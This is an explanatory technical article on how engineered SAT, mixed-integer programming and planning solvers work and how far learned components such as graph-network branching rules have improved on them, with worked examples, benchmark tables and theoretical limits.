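# Domains where general learning methods arrived without overtaking hand-engineered systems

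## What engineered solvers do and what overtaking them would mean

A solver is a program that takes a problem written in a fixed formal language and returns a solution, the best solution, or a proof that none exists. Airlines use solvers to schedule crews, chip designers use them to check circuits, and power companies use them to plan generation. An engineered system here means software whose algorithms and decision rules experts designed and tuned, often over decades.

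A general learning method acquires its behaviour from data or from trial and error, and it carries over between domains. The main examples are deep learning, reinforcement learning and large language models. Such methods displaced hand-built systems in image recognition and machine translation within a few years. Researchers also applied them to SAT solving, mixed-integer programming, classical planning, compiler optimization and chip placement, but the gains there were modest, partial or disputed for a long time. That began to change in 2025 and 2026, when language models matched or passed strong planners on one benchmark and started to write competitive SAT solvers. Judging these results requires some understanding of what the engineered systems do, and three of those systems are simple enough to work through by hand.

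### A SAT solver on four clauses

SAT is the problem of deciding whether the variables of a formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. It was the first problem proved NP-complete, by Cook and Levin. NP-completeness means roughly that nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every formula. Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues point out in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (2023) that SAT nevertheless became a practical tool for solving many kinds of other problems.

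Take five variables, *a* to *e*, and four clauses. Every clause needs at least one true entry.

1. not *a*, or not *c*, or *d*
2. not *c*, or *e*
3. not *d*, or not *e*
4. *b*, or *c*

Most modern solvers work by conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which runs like this:

- Decide: the solver sets *a* to true. No clause forces anything yet, so it sets *b* to true, and then *c*.
- Propagate: with *a* and *c* true, clause 1 can only hold if *d* is true. Clause 2 likewise forces *e* to be true.
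- Conflict: clause 3 forbids *d* and *e* from both being true.
- Learn: the solver traces the clash back. The value of *e* came from *c*, and the value of *d* came from *a* and *c* together. So *a* and *c* can never both be true, and the solver adds a fifth clause: not *a*, or not *c*.
- Backjump: *b* played no part in the clash. The solver therefore undoes both *c* and *b* in one step and returns to the point where only *a* had a value. The new clause now forces *c* to false, clause 4 forces *b* to true, and setting *d* to false finishes the job.

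In a large formula, a program that only retraced its last step could run into the same clash again for every combination of values of unrelated variables like *b*. The learned clause prevents this. This "learning" is logical deduction, not machine learning, and every added clause follows from the original ones. If the deductions end in a contradiction, the formula has no solution, and the chain of learned clauses serves as a proof that a separate program can check.

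But logic does not determine which variable to set next, when to abandon the current assignment and restart, or which of the millions of learned clauses to delete. Solvers make these choices using rules designed by experts. *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) traces several of these rules. The solver Chaff (2001) introduced an effective rule for choosing variables that took little computation, and Glucose won in 2011 and 2012 with a better measure of which learned clauses to keep.

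### Branch and bound on two variables

A mixed-integer program (MIP) is the problem of finding the best value of a linear objective under linear constraints, where some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a workshop builds *x* tables at a profit of 5 each and *y* chairs at a profit of 3 each. Labour limits it to 2*x* + 2*y* ≤ 7 and timber to 3*x* + *y* ≤ 9.

The solver first drops the whole-number requirement. The relaxed problem is easy to solve, and its best answer is *x* = 2.75, *y* = 0.75, with a profit of 16. This plan is unusable because it includes a fraction of a chair, but its profit is an upper bound. Dropping a requirement can never lower the best profit, so no whole-number plan can earn more than 16.

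Next the solver branches on *x*, which cannot be 2.75 and so must be at least 3 or at most 2. If *x* is at least 3, the best plan is three tables and no chairs, which uses all the timber and earns a profit of 15. If *x* is at most 2, the relaxed optimum is *x* = 2, *y* = 1.5, for a profit of 14.5. Since that is below 15, the solver discards the branch without searching it further. This proves that 15 is the maximum profit. Branching on *y* first would have left a subproblem with a bound of 15.5, which the solver could not have discarded without a further argument. On real problems the choice of branching variable has a large effect on running time.

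A cut can make branching unnecessary. Halving the labour constraint gives *x* + *y* ≤ 3.5, and because *x* and *y* are whole numbers, their sum cannot exceed 3. Adding *x* + *y* ≤ 3 rules out the fractional answer without ruling out any feasible whole-number plan. The optimum of the relaxed problem is then three tables and no chairs, which is already a whole-number plan. Commercial solvers such as Gurobi, CPLEX and Xpress combine many families of cuts with simplification steps, quick methods for finding good solutions early, and rules for when to use each.

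### Heuristic search on a delivery

Classical planning means finding a sequence of actions from a known start to a goal in a fully specified, deterministic world. Planners read their tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which describes each action by what must hold before it and what changes after it:

```
(:action load
  :parameters (?p ?l)
  :precondition (and (parcel-at ?p ?l) (truck-at ?l))
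  :effect (and (in-truck ?p)
               (not (parcel-at ?p ?l))))
```

The example also includes the actions *unload* and *drive*, and three towns, A, B and C, with roads between all of them. The truck starts in A, the parcel starts in B, and the goal is to get the parcel to A.

This world has 12 states (three places for the truck, four for the parcel), and a program could list them all. There are about 260 billion states with ten towns and ten parcels, so a planner estimates how far each state is from the goal and explores the promising ones first. One common estimate comes from a simplified world in which actions only add facts and never remove any, so a truck that drives from A to B is then in both towns. In that world the start is three actions from the goal (drive to B, load, unload in A), but the true distance is four.

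From the start, the truck can drive to B or to C. The estimate is 3 after driving to B and 4 after driving to C, so the search continues from B. Loading brings the estimate to 2, driving back to A brings it to 1, and unloading reaches the goal. LAMA, an engineered planner long used as a standard of comparison, combines an estimate of this kind with a count of subgoals that every plan must reach. Executing a plan shows whether it works, but not whether a shorter one exists, and planners built for speed do not guarantee the shortest plan.

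### Keeping score

Planning contests mostly count coverage, the number of tasks a planner solves within the time and memory limits. A mixed-integer programming solver may find a good solution long before it can prove that the solution is optimal, so these solvers are usually also measured by the optimality gap, the difference between the best solution found and the best bound proved, normally given as a percentage. If the workshop's solver has found the profit of 15 and has only the initial bound of 16 for the other branch, the gap is 1/15, or 6.7 percent. The gap falls to zero once the solver lowers that branch's bound to 14.5, which shows that the branch can't contain a better solution.

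The annual SAT Competition ranks its entrants by PAR-2, the average running time over all instances, with each unsolved instance counted as twice the time limit. If the limit is 5,000 seconds, for example, an unsolved instance counts as 10,000 seconds.

| | Instance 1 | Instance 2 | Instance 3 | Solved | PAR-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver P | 100 s | 400 s | unsolved (10,000) | 2 | 3,500 |
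| Solver Q | 2,000 s | 3,000 s | 4,000 s | 3 | 3,000 |
| Virtual best solver | 100 s | 400 s | 4,000 s | 3 | 1,500 |

Q wins, although P is many times faster on two of the three instances. The virtual best solver in the last row is a hypothetical solver that runs whichever available solver is fastest on each instance. The gap between it and the best real solver is the most that could be gained by choosing among existing solvers.

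Margins at the top are thin. In the parallel track of 2025 the SAT Competition lists the winner with a PAR-2 of 394.56 and 337 solved instances, and the runner-up with 406.87 and 334. The measure is also easy to abuse once someone turns it into a speed-up factor. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, show this with their own data. They compared MIP solvers from around 2001 with those of 2020 on one benchmark set and varied nothing but the time limit and the penalty for an unsolved instance:

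| Time limit | Penalty 1× | Penalty 10× | Penalty 100× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

The speed-up for the same software ranges from a factor of 37 to a factor of 8,125. Such a factor is close to meaningless unless the report also states the time limit and how failures were treated.

### Decades of improvement by hand

Koch and colleagues therefore reported two numbers. On the 105 MIP instances that both generations could solve within 24 hours, the virtual best solver of 2020 was about 50 times faster than that of 2001 on the same modern computer, a gain of 22 percent a year. Of the 240 instances in the 2017 edition of MIPLIB, the standard benchmark library, 149 could not be solved by any old solver within 24 hours. The new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds on these.

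Better algorithms made MIP solvers 50 times faster over this period and turned hopeless instances into routine ones. *Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching*, by Bayramoğlu, Nemhauser and Sahinidis, gives the often-quoted factor of 1,000, which includes a factor of about 20 from faster computers. Koch and colleagues concede that tuning might inflate the algorithmic gain, since developers had worked hard on exactly these benchmark libraries. Still, the solvers do work differently. Of 339 test instances, the old solvers finished two without any branching, as in the workshop example after the cut, and the new ones finished 25.

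Koch and colleagues attribute the progress to new cuts, new methods for finding good solutions early, symmetry detection and "a large number of tricks for the bag". Vendors do not disclose everything, so outsiders cannot tell how much each technique contributed. The techniques also interact. One simplification step makes the next possible, and when a developer switches a component off, others make up part of the loss. In Koch and colleagues' experience, each new idea helps a smaller share of instances than the last.

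For SAT the evidence is even more direct, because Biere and colleagues tracked down the winners of past competitions, repaired the code so that it compiled again, and ran everything on the same machines from 2016 with 5,000 seconds per instance. Their later talk, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2024), in *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving*, adds a collection of 5,355 instances from two decades. These are the numbers of instances solved:

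| Solver | 2011 set (300) | 2022 set (400) | Two-decade set (5,355) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1997) | 35 | 7 | 795 |
| Chaff (2001) | 103 | 47 | 1,715 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 193 | 190 | 3,027 |
| MapleCOMSPS (2016) | 217 | 237 | 3,570 |
| Kissat (2020) | 242 | 276 | 3,886 |
| Kissat-MAB (2021) | 245 | 284 | 3,953 |

Almost all of this is expert work. Two rows are arguably exceptions because their solvers use some learning. MapleCOMSPS chooses variables partly by a rule that estimates from recent experience how useful each one is, and Kissat-MAB switches between two rules for choosing variables with a multi-armed bandit, a simple trial-and-error method. Kissat-MAB solves eight more instances of the 2022 set than plain Kissat, which solves 269 more than Grasp.

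Biere and colleagues set out to rebut a public claim by two prominent researchers, Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva, that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in close to two decades. Biere and colleagues build competition solvers or help run the competition, which they list as a threat to validity. They also list the fact that developers tune each new solver on the instances of earlier years. The order of the solvers is the same in the 2011 column, which weakens the suspicion that recent test sets simply favour recent solvers. The table does not show how far the progress extends beyond competition instances. Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested the winners of 2016 to 2020 inside programs that call a SAT solver repeatedly on slightly changed formulas, and found no improvement over MiniSat except on two families of instances.

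A learning method therefore has to overtake solvers that keep improving. If a MIP solver speeds up by 22 percent a year, a five-year-old version takes about 2.7 times as long as the current one, so comparing a new method with the old version can exaggerate its speed advantage by that factor.

### Where learning can enter

A trained model can replace the engineered system outright, reading the instance and writing out an answer. For the workshop it might output three tables and no chairs, which is correct, and anyone can check that the plan respects both limits. But it doesn't provide the 14.5, the evidence that no better plan exists. An unsatisfiable formula is a harder case, because there is no assignment to check and answering "no" doesn't prove that none exists.

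A learned component is more modest, because a trained model makes only one kind of decision inside an otherwise engineered system. Bayramoğlu and colleagues, for instance, trained small linear models to predict a score that the solver SCIP can use to choose its branching variable, but that is slow to compute exactly. A poor prediction makes the search longer but cannot make the answer wrong, since the solver still uses bounds to decide what to discard. The gain is also limited, because everything outside that one decision stays as the experts designed it.

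Learning methods can also be used to write the solver's code. In code search, a language model proposes changes to a program, an evaluator tests them, and the search keeps the best versions. The resulting program runs without the model, so it needs no more computation than other solvers and can enter the same contests. But unlike a bad branching choice, a programming error can make the solver give false answers.

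### What a fair claim has to hold fixed

Overtaking means doing the same task better than the best engineered system, on the same inputs, while reporting the computation used and any guarantees. The SAT community has written much of this into its rules. *The SAT Practitioner's Manifesto v1.0* calls for publicly available benchmarks, a general benchmark set from the last three years, and a comparison with the state of the art.

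The choice of test instances matters most when comparing solvers. The SAT Competition requires each team in its main track to submit 20 new instances, including at least 10 that MiniSat can't solve within a minute but the team's own solver can solve within an hour. This rule still leaves room for luck or strategy. The 2023 winner, SBVA-CaDiCaL, solved 285 of that year's 400 instances, while the 2022 winner solved 232. On the 2022 instances, SBVA-CaDiCaL solved 272, fewer than the 2020 version of Kissat. Biere and colleagues ask whether several teams had submitted instances that suited a technique they were all relying on. This concern is greater for a learned method, because its training distribution, the family of instances its examples come from, may match the test set by design.

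Comparisons between solvers need to account for both hardware and time. KIT (2026), the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, reports that the best sequential solver at the 2026 competition handled 276 inputs in up to 5,000 seconds each, while the best entry on 32 cores handled 300 in up to 1,000 seconds and the best on 800 cores handled 301 in up to 200. The largest machine could therefore use 32 times as much processor time per input as the single core, and it solved 25 more inputs. Comparing a neural network on a graphics processor with a solver on one ordinary core has the same problem, and moving the network to an ordinary processor can reverse the result. The main track avoids this problem because the 2026 rules in the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* give all entrants the same type of machine, 5,000 seconds and 32 gigabytes of memory. These rules don't cover training time, which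 matters little for a method that will solve thousands of similar instances but may be the largest part of the total time when there is only one hard instance to solve.

Casual comparisons most easily overlook the requirement that a solver guarantee its answers. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran old solvers on a 2019 computer against new solvers on a 1999 computer to see whether hardware or software had contributed more. Biere and colleagues rejected the experiment because the old programs, run without repairs, gave wrong answers on some inputs. Wrong answers are often fast. On one formula, zChaff reported within 0.1 seconds that a solution existed when there was none. The SAT Competition's *Output Format* therefore requires main-track solvers to write out a proof whenever they report that a formula has no solution, and an independent checker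 examines it. Proofs can slow a solver down. KIT also entered a version of its parallel solver that checks proofs as it runs, and that version did significantly worse, though its underlying solvers were also different.

Comparisons should also account for tuning effort. SCIP has more than 1,600 parameters, and Bayramoğlu and colleagues note that the default values are meant for general use and can be far from optimal for a specialized application. If a model trained on 10,000 set-covering problems beats SCIP's defaults on further set-covering problems, the result shows that specialization helps. Testing whether learning is a better way to specialize than tuning SCIP requires giving SCIP the same 10,000 problems and a comparable budget for adjusting its parameters.

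## Theory: when a learned decision can pay, and what it cannot change

A learned component has to save more time than it uses. Suppose a branch-and-bound solver visits *N* nodes, or subproblems, and spends a time *t* on each. A trained model now chooses the branching variable at every node. Each call to the model adds a time *c*, and its better choices remove a fraction *r* of the nodes. The running time changes from *Nt* to *N*(1 − *r*)(*t* + *c*), so

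speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *r*)(1 + *c*/*t*))

and the model breaks even when *r* = *c*/(*t* + *c*). If a node takes 20 milliseconds and a call takes 5, the model has to remove 20 percent of the nodes just to avoid slowing the solver down. These are the speed-ups for *t* = 20 ms and some other illustrative values:

| Cost of a call | 20% fewer nodes | 50% fewer nodes | 90% fewer nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
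| 0.5 ms | 1.22 | 1.95 | 9.76 |
| 5 ms | 1.00 | 1.60 | 8.00 |
| 50 ms | 0.36 | 0.57 | 2.86 |

A smaller search tree is therefore not yet a faster solver.

The extra time *c* can be negative if the model replaces something slower. The usual candidate for replacement is strong branching, a rule that tries out each variable before choosing one. In the workshop example, strong branching would solve four relaxed subproblems, two for each variable. Branching on *x* lowers the bound of 16 by 1.5 on one side and by 1 on the other, and branching on *y* lowers it by 1 and 0.5. Multiplying the two drops gives *x* a score of 1.5 and *y* a score of 0.5, so the solver branches on *x*.

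*Rethinking the Capacity of Graph Neural Networks for Branching Strategy* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports solving times for one MIPLIB instance. SCIP with its standard settings needed 851 nodes and 61.04 seconds, including 42.97 seconds of strong branching. Without strong branching and the rules that depend on it, SCIP needed 35,548 nodes and 531 seconds. Strong branching thus took most of the solving time but saved much more than it took. A perfect imitation that took no time would reduce the total to 18.07 seconds, 3.4 times faster than the standard settings. If each call took 5 milliseconds, the total would be about 22 seconds, and the tree could grow to roughly 2,300 nodes before the imitation was no faster than the standard settings. These estimates rest on a single instance and assume that all nodes take the same time, but they explain why so much research on learned branching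 imitates strong branching.

### Why SAT solvers can afford few calls

A CDCL solver makes a decision and propagates its consequences in microseconds. Suppose this takes 10 microseconds, and a neural network takes one millisecond to choose each decision, which is fast for a large formula. The network would then have to remove 99 percent of the decisions to match the solver's original running time.

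If a single call to the model at the start takes 5 seconds and the solver would otherwise run for 1,000, the call saves time overall if it shortens the search by more than 0.5 percent. On a formula that the solver finishes in 2 seconds, the same call can only lose time. Calling the model for one millisecond every 10,000 decisions also adds only about one percent to the run time. But a model that runs this rarely cannot respond to each new partial assignment, so it has to supply something the solver can keep using between calls, such as initial scores for the variables or the value to try first for each one.

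### Losing time and losing answers

Lodi (2024), in *Machine Learning Augmented Branch and Bound for Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, requires learned components to keep exact solvers' guarantees that solutions are feasible and, sometimes, optimal. Whether they do depends on which decision is learned.

| Decision made by the model | Cost of a bad prediction |
|---|---|
| Which variable to branch on | Time |
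| Which of several valid cuts to add | Time |
| Which value to try first | Time |
| Discarding a subproblem without a proven bound | The best solution may be lost |
| Fixing variables at predicted values | The best solution, or every solution, may be lost |
| Removing actions from a planning task | The only plan may be lost |

Whether a prediction can change the answer depends on how the solver uses it. Suppose a model predicts that the workshop should build two tables. If the solver fixes *x* at 2, it finds two tables and one chair, for a profit of 13, and proves that this is optimal for the restricted problem, although the optimum for the full problem is 15. If the model predicts four tables and the solver fixes *x* at 4, the restricted problem has no solution, because four tables need more timber than the workshop has. But if the solver uses either prediction only as a starting point and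 then searches as usual, it still reaches 15 and proves that this is optimal.

In SAT solving, fixing a variable wrongly can turn a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one. A proof checker would catch the false answer, since the fixed value does not follow from the clauses, but it can't recover the right one. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) relies on such checking to use untrusted solver code. Similarly, if a planner drops a needed action, any plan it finds can still be executed, but failing to find a plan no longer means that none exists.

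### Instances that no branching rule makes easy

A model that only affects speed does not change how the solver reasons or the limits of that reasoning. CDCL solvers reason by resolution, a rule that combines two clauses when one contains a variable and the other contains its negation. For example, resolution derives "*q* or *s*" from "*p* or *q*" and "not *p* or *s*".

Learning the clause from the four-clause formula took two such steps. One of clauses 2 and 3 contains *e* and the other contains "not *e*", so combining them gives "not *c*, or not *d*". Combining this with clause 1, which contains *d*, gives "not *a*, or not *c*". Every learned clause comes from a short chain of such steps. When the solver reports that a formula has no solution, its run therefore contains a refutation by resolution, a derivation that ends in a contradiction. If even the shortest refutation is exponentially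 long, so is the run, whichever variables the solver chooses and whenever it restarts.

The pigeonhole formulas have this property. They state that *n* + 1 pigeons each sit in one of *n* holes and that no two share a hole, which is impossible. Haken proved in 1985 that their resolution refutations grow exponentially with *n*. The difficulty comes from resolution, since counting the pigeons and holes shows the contradiction at once. If the problem is written as a mixed-integer program with one capacity constraint per hole, it is impossible even before branching, because the pigeons need at least *n* + 1 places and the holes offer at most *n*.

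XOR constraints are another example. Each one specifies whether the number of true variables among those it lists is odd or even. For example, three constraints might require exactly one of *a* and *b* to be true, exactly one of *b* and *c*, and exactly one of *a* and *c*. If we add them as equations, with 1 + 1 = 0, every variable cancels and we get 0 = 1, a contradiction. Resolution can also refute these three constraints easily, but not large systems with many interlocking constraints. Green and colleagues note that CDCL can need exponentially large refutations of XOR constraints that Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for systems of equations, solves in polynomial time. But Gaussian elimination can't handle other kinds of clauses.

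Branch and bound has the same kind of limit. *Learning to Branch* (Balcan, Dick and colleagues, 2018) uses an example by Jeroslow with *n* variables, each 0 or 1, where *n* is odd and the only constraint is that twice their sum equals *n*. No solution exists, because twice a whole number is even. Yet every branch-and-bound search needs at least 2^((*n*−1)/2) nodes to prove this, which is more than a million for 41 variables.

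Cuts can remove such a barrier. *Theoretical Challenges in Learning for Branch-and-Cut* (Cheng and Basu, 2026) considers a set of separate triangles, from which the solver must pick as many corners as possible without picking two that are joined. The relaxed problem takes half of every corner, for a total of 1.5 per triangle, while the true maximum is 1. With 20 triangles, any branching rule produces at least 2,097,151 nodes. Adding one cut per triangle, which limits the sum of its three corners to at most 1, lets the solver finish at the first node. If the limit is 1.001 instead, the cuts still close 99.8 percent of the gap between the relaxed and the true optimum, but the smallest possible tree again has 2,097,151 nodes. This last result assumes a simplified solver. A real solver can round the bound of 20.02 down to 20, because the objective must be a whole number, and stop.

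All these lower bounds apply only to particular families of instances. Resolution lower bounds don't apply to satisfiable formulas, where a good enough model could in principle set every variable correctly on the first try. They also don't rule out large gains on unsatisfiable formulas with short refutations, where a model could help the solver find one. For mixed-integer programs, *Exploiting Instance and Variable Similarity to Improve Learning-Enhanced Branching* (2022) cites a proof that certain random problems have trees of polynomial size with high probability if the solver always continues from the node with the best bound. A learning method can also avoid the limit by changing how the solver reasons, as some SAT solvers written by language models do.

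### Problems that look identical to a graph neural network

A model also has to be able to represent the decision. For mixed-integer programs, researchers mostly use graph neural networks, which treat the problem as a network of variables and constraints. In standard message-passing models, each variable and constraint starts with a few numbers, such as objective coefficients and limits. In every round, the model updates each constraint's numbers using those of its variables, and each variable's numbers using those of its constraints.

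Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *On Representing Mixed-Integer Linear Programs by Graph Neural Networks*, constructed two problems that this procedure cannot distinguish. Both have six variables that must be 0 or 1, and six equations:

- Ring: *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 1, *x*₂ + *x*₃ = 1, *x*₃ + *x*₄ = 1, *x*₄ + *x*₅ = 1, *x*₅ + *x*₆ = 1, *x*₆ + *x*₁ = 1
- Two triangles: *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 1, *x*₂ + *x*₃ = 1, *x*₃ + *x*₁ = 1, *x*₄ + *x*₅ = 1, *x*₅ + *x*₆ = 1, *x*₆ + *x*₄ = 1

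Alternating 0 and 1 solves the ring. The triangles have no solution with 0s and 1s, because adding the first three equations gives 2(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃) = 3. But in both problems every variable starts with the same numbers and appears in two equations, and every equation contains two variables. After any number of rounds, all six variables therefore still have identical values, which are the same in both problems, and adding layers or training doesn't change this.

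The later work by Chen and colleagues extends this to branching. They compare two problems with eight variables each. In one, the variables are linked in a ring, and in the other they form two triangles and a separate pair. Both problems minimize the sum of the variables while requiring each linked pair to sum to at least 1. Under the product rule, every variable in the ring has a strong-branching score of 0. In the other problem, each triangle variable scores 0.25 and each variable in the pair scores 0. A message-passing network has to give all sixteen variables the same score. A second-order network, which computes with pairs of nodes instead of single nodes, can reproduce strong-branching scores on any distribution of problems to any desired accuracy, with probability as close to 1 as desired. But 1,000 variables form a million ordered pairs, so each call requires more computation, which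 raises *c*.

It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Chen and colleagues found that for about a quarter of the problems in MIPLIB 2017, the procedure separates the variables and constraints into fewer than half as many groups as there are items. Attaching a random number to each item breaks the ties, though it can make training harder. In their experiment, networks of every size failed on 1,000 problems with such symmetries and fitted them perfectly once the random numbers were added, but these results were on the training problems. Extra inputs can also help. In the six-variable example, solving the relaxed problem gives a solver a whole-number answer for the ring and only halves for the triangles, and branching once then proves that the triangles are impossible. So the theorem is a stronger objection to networks that replace the solver than to networks that work inside it.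 The positive results establish only that a suitable network exists, not how large it is or whether training would find it.

### What training examples can guarantee

Balcan and colleagues asked how many examples it takes to tune a branching rule reliably. Their rule scores a variable by adding *μ* times the smaller of its two bound drops to (1 − *μ*) times the larger. In the workshop problem, with *μ* set to 5/6 as in SCIP, *x* scores 1.08 and *y* scores 0.58.

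Balcan and colleagues proved that a good value of *μ* can be learned from examples, even though a tiny change in *μ* can change the whole tree. For a problem with *n* yes-or-no variables, the range from 0 to 1 splits into at most 2^(*n*(*n*−1)/2) · *n*^*n* intervals, and the tree stays the same within each interval. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of this count, so roughly with the square of *n*. With that many examples from a distribution, the weight that works best on them is close to the best for the distribution as a whole.

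Balcan and colleagues also showed why examples are necessary. They joined a large and a small copy of Jeroslow's impossible problem so that the solver had to refute only one, and chose the objective so that *μ* determines which copy it works on. For any narrow interval between 1/3 and 1/2, they could build a distribution of problems on which values of *μ* inside the interval give trees of constant size and all other values give trees of exponential expected size. SCIP's 5/6 was the best of five fixed values in an experiment, but on such a distribution all five would give trees of exponential expected size.

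The guarantee compares the learned weight only with other weights for the same rules, not with the best possible branching, and it holds only for new problems from the same distribution. The worst-case number of training examples required is also large. In the standard formula, it grows with the square of the ratio between the cap on tree size and the tolerated error. With 100 variables, a cap of 100,000 nodes and a tolerance of 1,000, the formula gives tens of millions of examples before constants. Balcan and colleagues give a second bound that is far lower when the data are well structured. *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Branch-and-Cut* (2021) extends the analysis to rules that also choose the next node, and *Generalization Guarantees for Learning Branch-and-Cut Policies in Integer Programming* (2025) extends it to neural networks.

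These guarantees concern the size of the tree, but many learned branching rules are trained to imitate the scores or choices of strong branching. Cheng and Basu showed that imitating these accurately does not guarantee a small tree. They constructed problems on which strong branching needs at most 2*n* + 1 nodes, while a model whose scores differ from it by an arbitrarily small amount needs at least 2^(*n*+1) − 1. For *n* = 20, that is 41 nodes against about two million. This happens because some scores are nearly tied, so a negligible error repeatedly changes which variable is chosen. In another construction with *n* = 100, a model that departs from strong branching at only 10 of the nodes on strong branching's own path needs more than 29,000 nodes instead of 201.

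Cheng and Basu stress that these are worst cases and don't contradict the good results of learned branching on structured problems. For training by imitation, they suggest penalizing errors according to how close the competing scores are. They also suggest testing a model by flipping some of its decisions to see how much the tree grows.

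## Experiments with learned branching and cutting in mixed-integer solvers

Most experiments with machine learning in MIP solvers concern the choice of branching variable. Strang, Alès and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Planning in Branch-and-Bound* that is useful for comparing the engineered rules. The task is to maximize 13*x* + 8*y* subject to *x* + 2*y* ≤ 10 and 5*x* + 2*y* ≤ 20, where *x* and *y* are non-negative whole numbers. The relaxed optimum is *x* = 2.5, *y* = 3.75, which gives an upper bound of 62.5. Both variables are fractional, so the solver could branch on either.

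### Scoring the candidates at one node

Strong branching scores the candidates as in the workshop problem, by multiplying the two drops in the bound:

| Candidate | Bound after rounding down | Bound after rounding up | Drops | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 58 | 59 | 4.5 and 3.5 | 15.75 |
| *y* | 60.4 | 58 | 2.1 and 4.5 | 9.45 |

The solver branches on *x*. Scoring two candidates takes little computation, but in the larger independent-set problems of Bayramoğlu and colleagues, a node can have more than 800 candidates, so strong branching would solve over 1,600 relaxed problems to make one decision.

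Pseudocost branching estimates how much each branch will lower the bound from the drops in earlier branchings. Rounding *y* down from 3.75 to 3 lowered the bound by 2.1 over a distance of 0.75, or 2.8 per unit. Rounding it up lowered the bound by 4.5 over a distance of 0.25, or 18 per unit. Suppose the solver now moves to the node with *x* ≥ 3, where the relaxed optimum is *x* = 3, *y* = 2.5 and the bound is 59. The pseudocosts predict drops of 1.4 and 9 without solving another relaxation. The first prediction is correct, but the second is wrong because no solution has both *x* ≥ 3 and *y* ≥ 3, so the solver could discard that branch at once. In a real search the pseudocosts are averages over many branchings, and they are least reliable at the start, when there are few branchings to average.

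Reliability branching combines the two rules by applying strong branching to a variable until the solver has branched on it often enough, then switching to its pseudocosts. Most of the slow computation therefore happens near the top of the tree, where a bad choice matters most. SCIP's default rule is a version of this that also uses other signals, such as how often a variable has led to a discarded subproblem.

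In *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gasse, Ferroni and colleagues (2019) compared strong branching at every node with SCIP's default rule on randomly generated problems. On the easy set-covering problems, strong branching needed fewer nodes (17 against 54) but more time (17.3 seconds against 9.0). On the hard ones, strong branching finished none of its runs within an hour, while the default rule finished 65 of 100.

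### Imitating strong branching with a network

Gasse and colleagues' design became the standard. At each node, a message-passing network takes the current problem as a bipartite graph whose edges link variables to constraints. The example above has two variables, two constraints and four edges, with coefficients 1, 2, 5 and 2. Each variable has features such as its objective coefficient and relaxed value (13 and 2.5 for *x*), and each constraint has its own features.

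After a single round of updates, a small final network gives each variable a score, and the scores become probabilities over the branching candidates.

The network is trained on decisions that strong branching made on other problems of the same family. For each decision, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to strong branching's choice. If it gives *x* a probability of 0.7 in the example, the loss is 0.36, and at 0.9 it is 0.11. The network has to learn only the choice, which is easier than reproducing the scores 15.75 and 9.45. Gasse and colleagues used 100,000 decisions from 10,000 instances per family. On new set-covering problems, the network's first choice had the highest strong-branching score 65.5 percent of the time, and one of its first five choices did 92.4 percent of the time.

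Once the network is trained, the solver calls it at every node, branches on the variable with the highest probability, and solves the two new subproblems.

The network's search trees are still much larger than those of strong branching, with 134 nodes against 17 on the easy set-covering problems. Most of this difference probably comes from side effects of strong branching rather than from its choice of variable. The many relaxed problems it solves also give the solver tighter limits on variables and other useful information, which an imitation doesn't provide. When Bayramoğlu and colleagues switched these side effects off, strong branching needed 123 nodes on small set-covering problems and the network needed 137. A more accurate imitation could therefore shrink the trees only slightly on those problems.

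### Results on single instance families

Gasse and colleagues tested four families:

- set covering: choosing the cheapest collection of sets that together contain every item
- combinatorial auctions: choosing the most valuable bids that don't compete for the same item
- capacitated facility location: choosing which sites to open and which customers each one serves
- maximum independent set: choosing as many points of a network as possible without taking two that are linked

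"Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks" describes a learned branching rule for four families of problems. A separate network for each family was trained on small instances and tested on new instances of three sizes, with 20 instances per size and five random seeds. Earlier learned rules had run in simplified solvers, but this one ran in SCIP 6.0.1 with its simplification steps, cuts and heuristics active. It had a lower average time than SCIP's default rule in 11 of the 12 combinations of family and size. It reduced average time by 41 percent on medium auctions and 11 percent on hard set covering. On medium independent-set problems, the network was slower, averaging 193 seconds against the default rule's 111, and solved 82 of 100 runs while the default rule solved all of them. On hard independent-set problems the average times were almost equal, but the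 network solved 29 runs and the default rule 42.

The network ran on a graphics processor, which MIP solvers don't normally use. Gupta, Gasse and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid Models for Learning to Branch*, repeated the experiment with the network on an ordinary processor. They also built a cheaper hybrid, which runs the graph network only once, at the first node. At later nodes a small network scores the candidates from a few quickly computed features, and the output of the first network rescales its internal values. Bayramoğlu and colleagues later used still simpler models in SCIP 8.0.0. These are the average times in seconds on set covering:

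| Experiment and size | SCIP's default rule | Graph network, graphics processor | Graph network, ordinary processor | Cheaper model, ordinary processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gasse and colleagues, medium | 60 | 42 | – | – |
| Gupta and colleagues, medium | 95 | 54 | 242 | 64 |
| Bayramoğlu and colleagues, medium | 60 | 48 | 125 | 41 |
| Gasse and colleagues, large | 1,677 | 1,490 | – | – |
| Gupta and colleagues, large | 1,888 | 1,536 | 2,700 | 1,843 |
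| Bayramoğlu and colleagues, large | 1,281 | 1,515 | 3,250 | 1,205 |

Machines and time limits differ between rows, so times are comparable only within a row. Unsolved runs count as the full time limit, so the 2,700 seconds in the fifth row means that no run finished.

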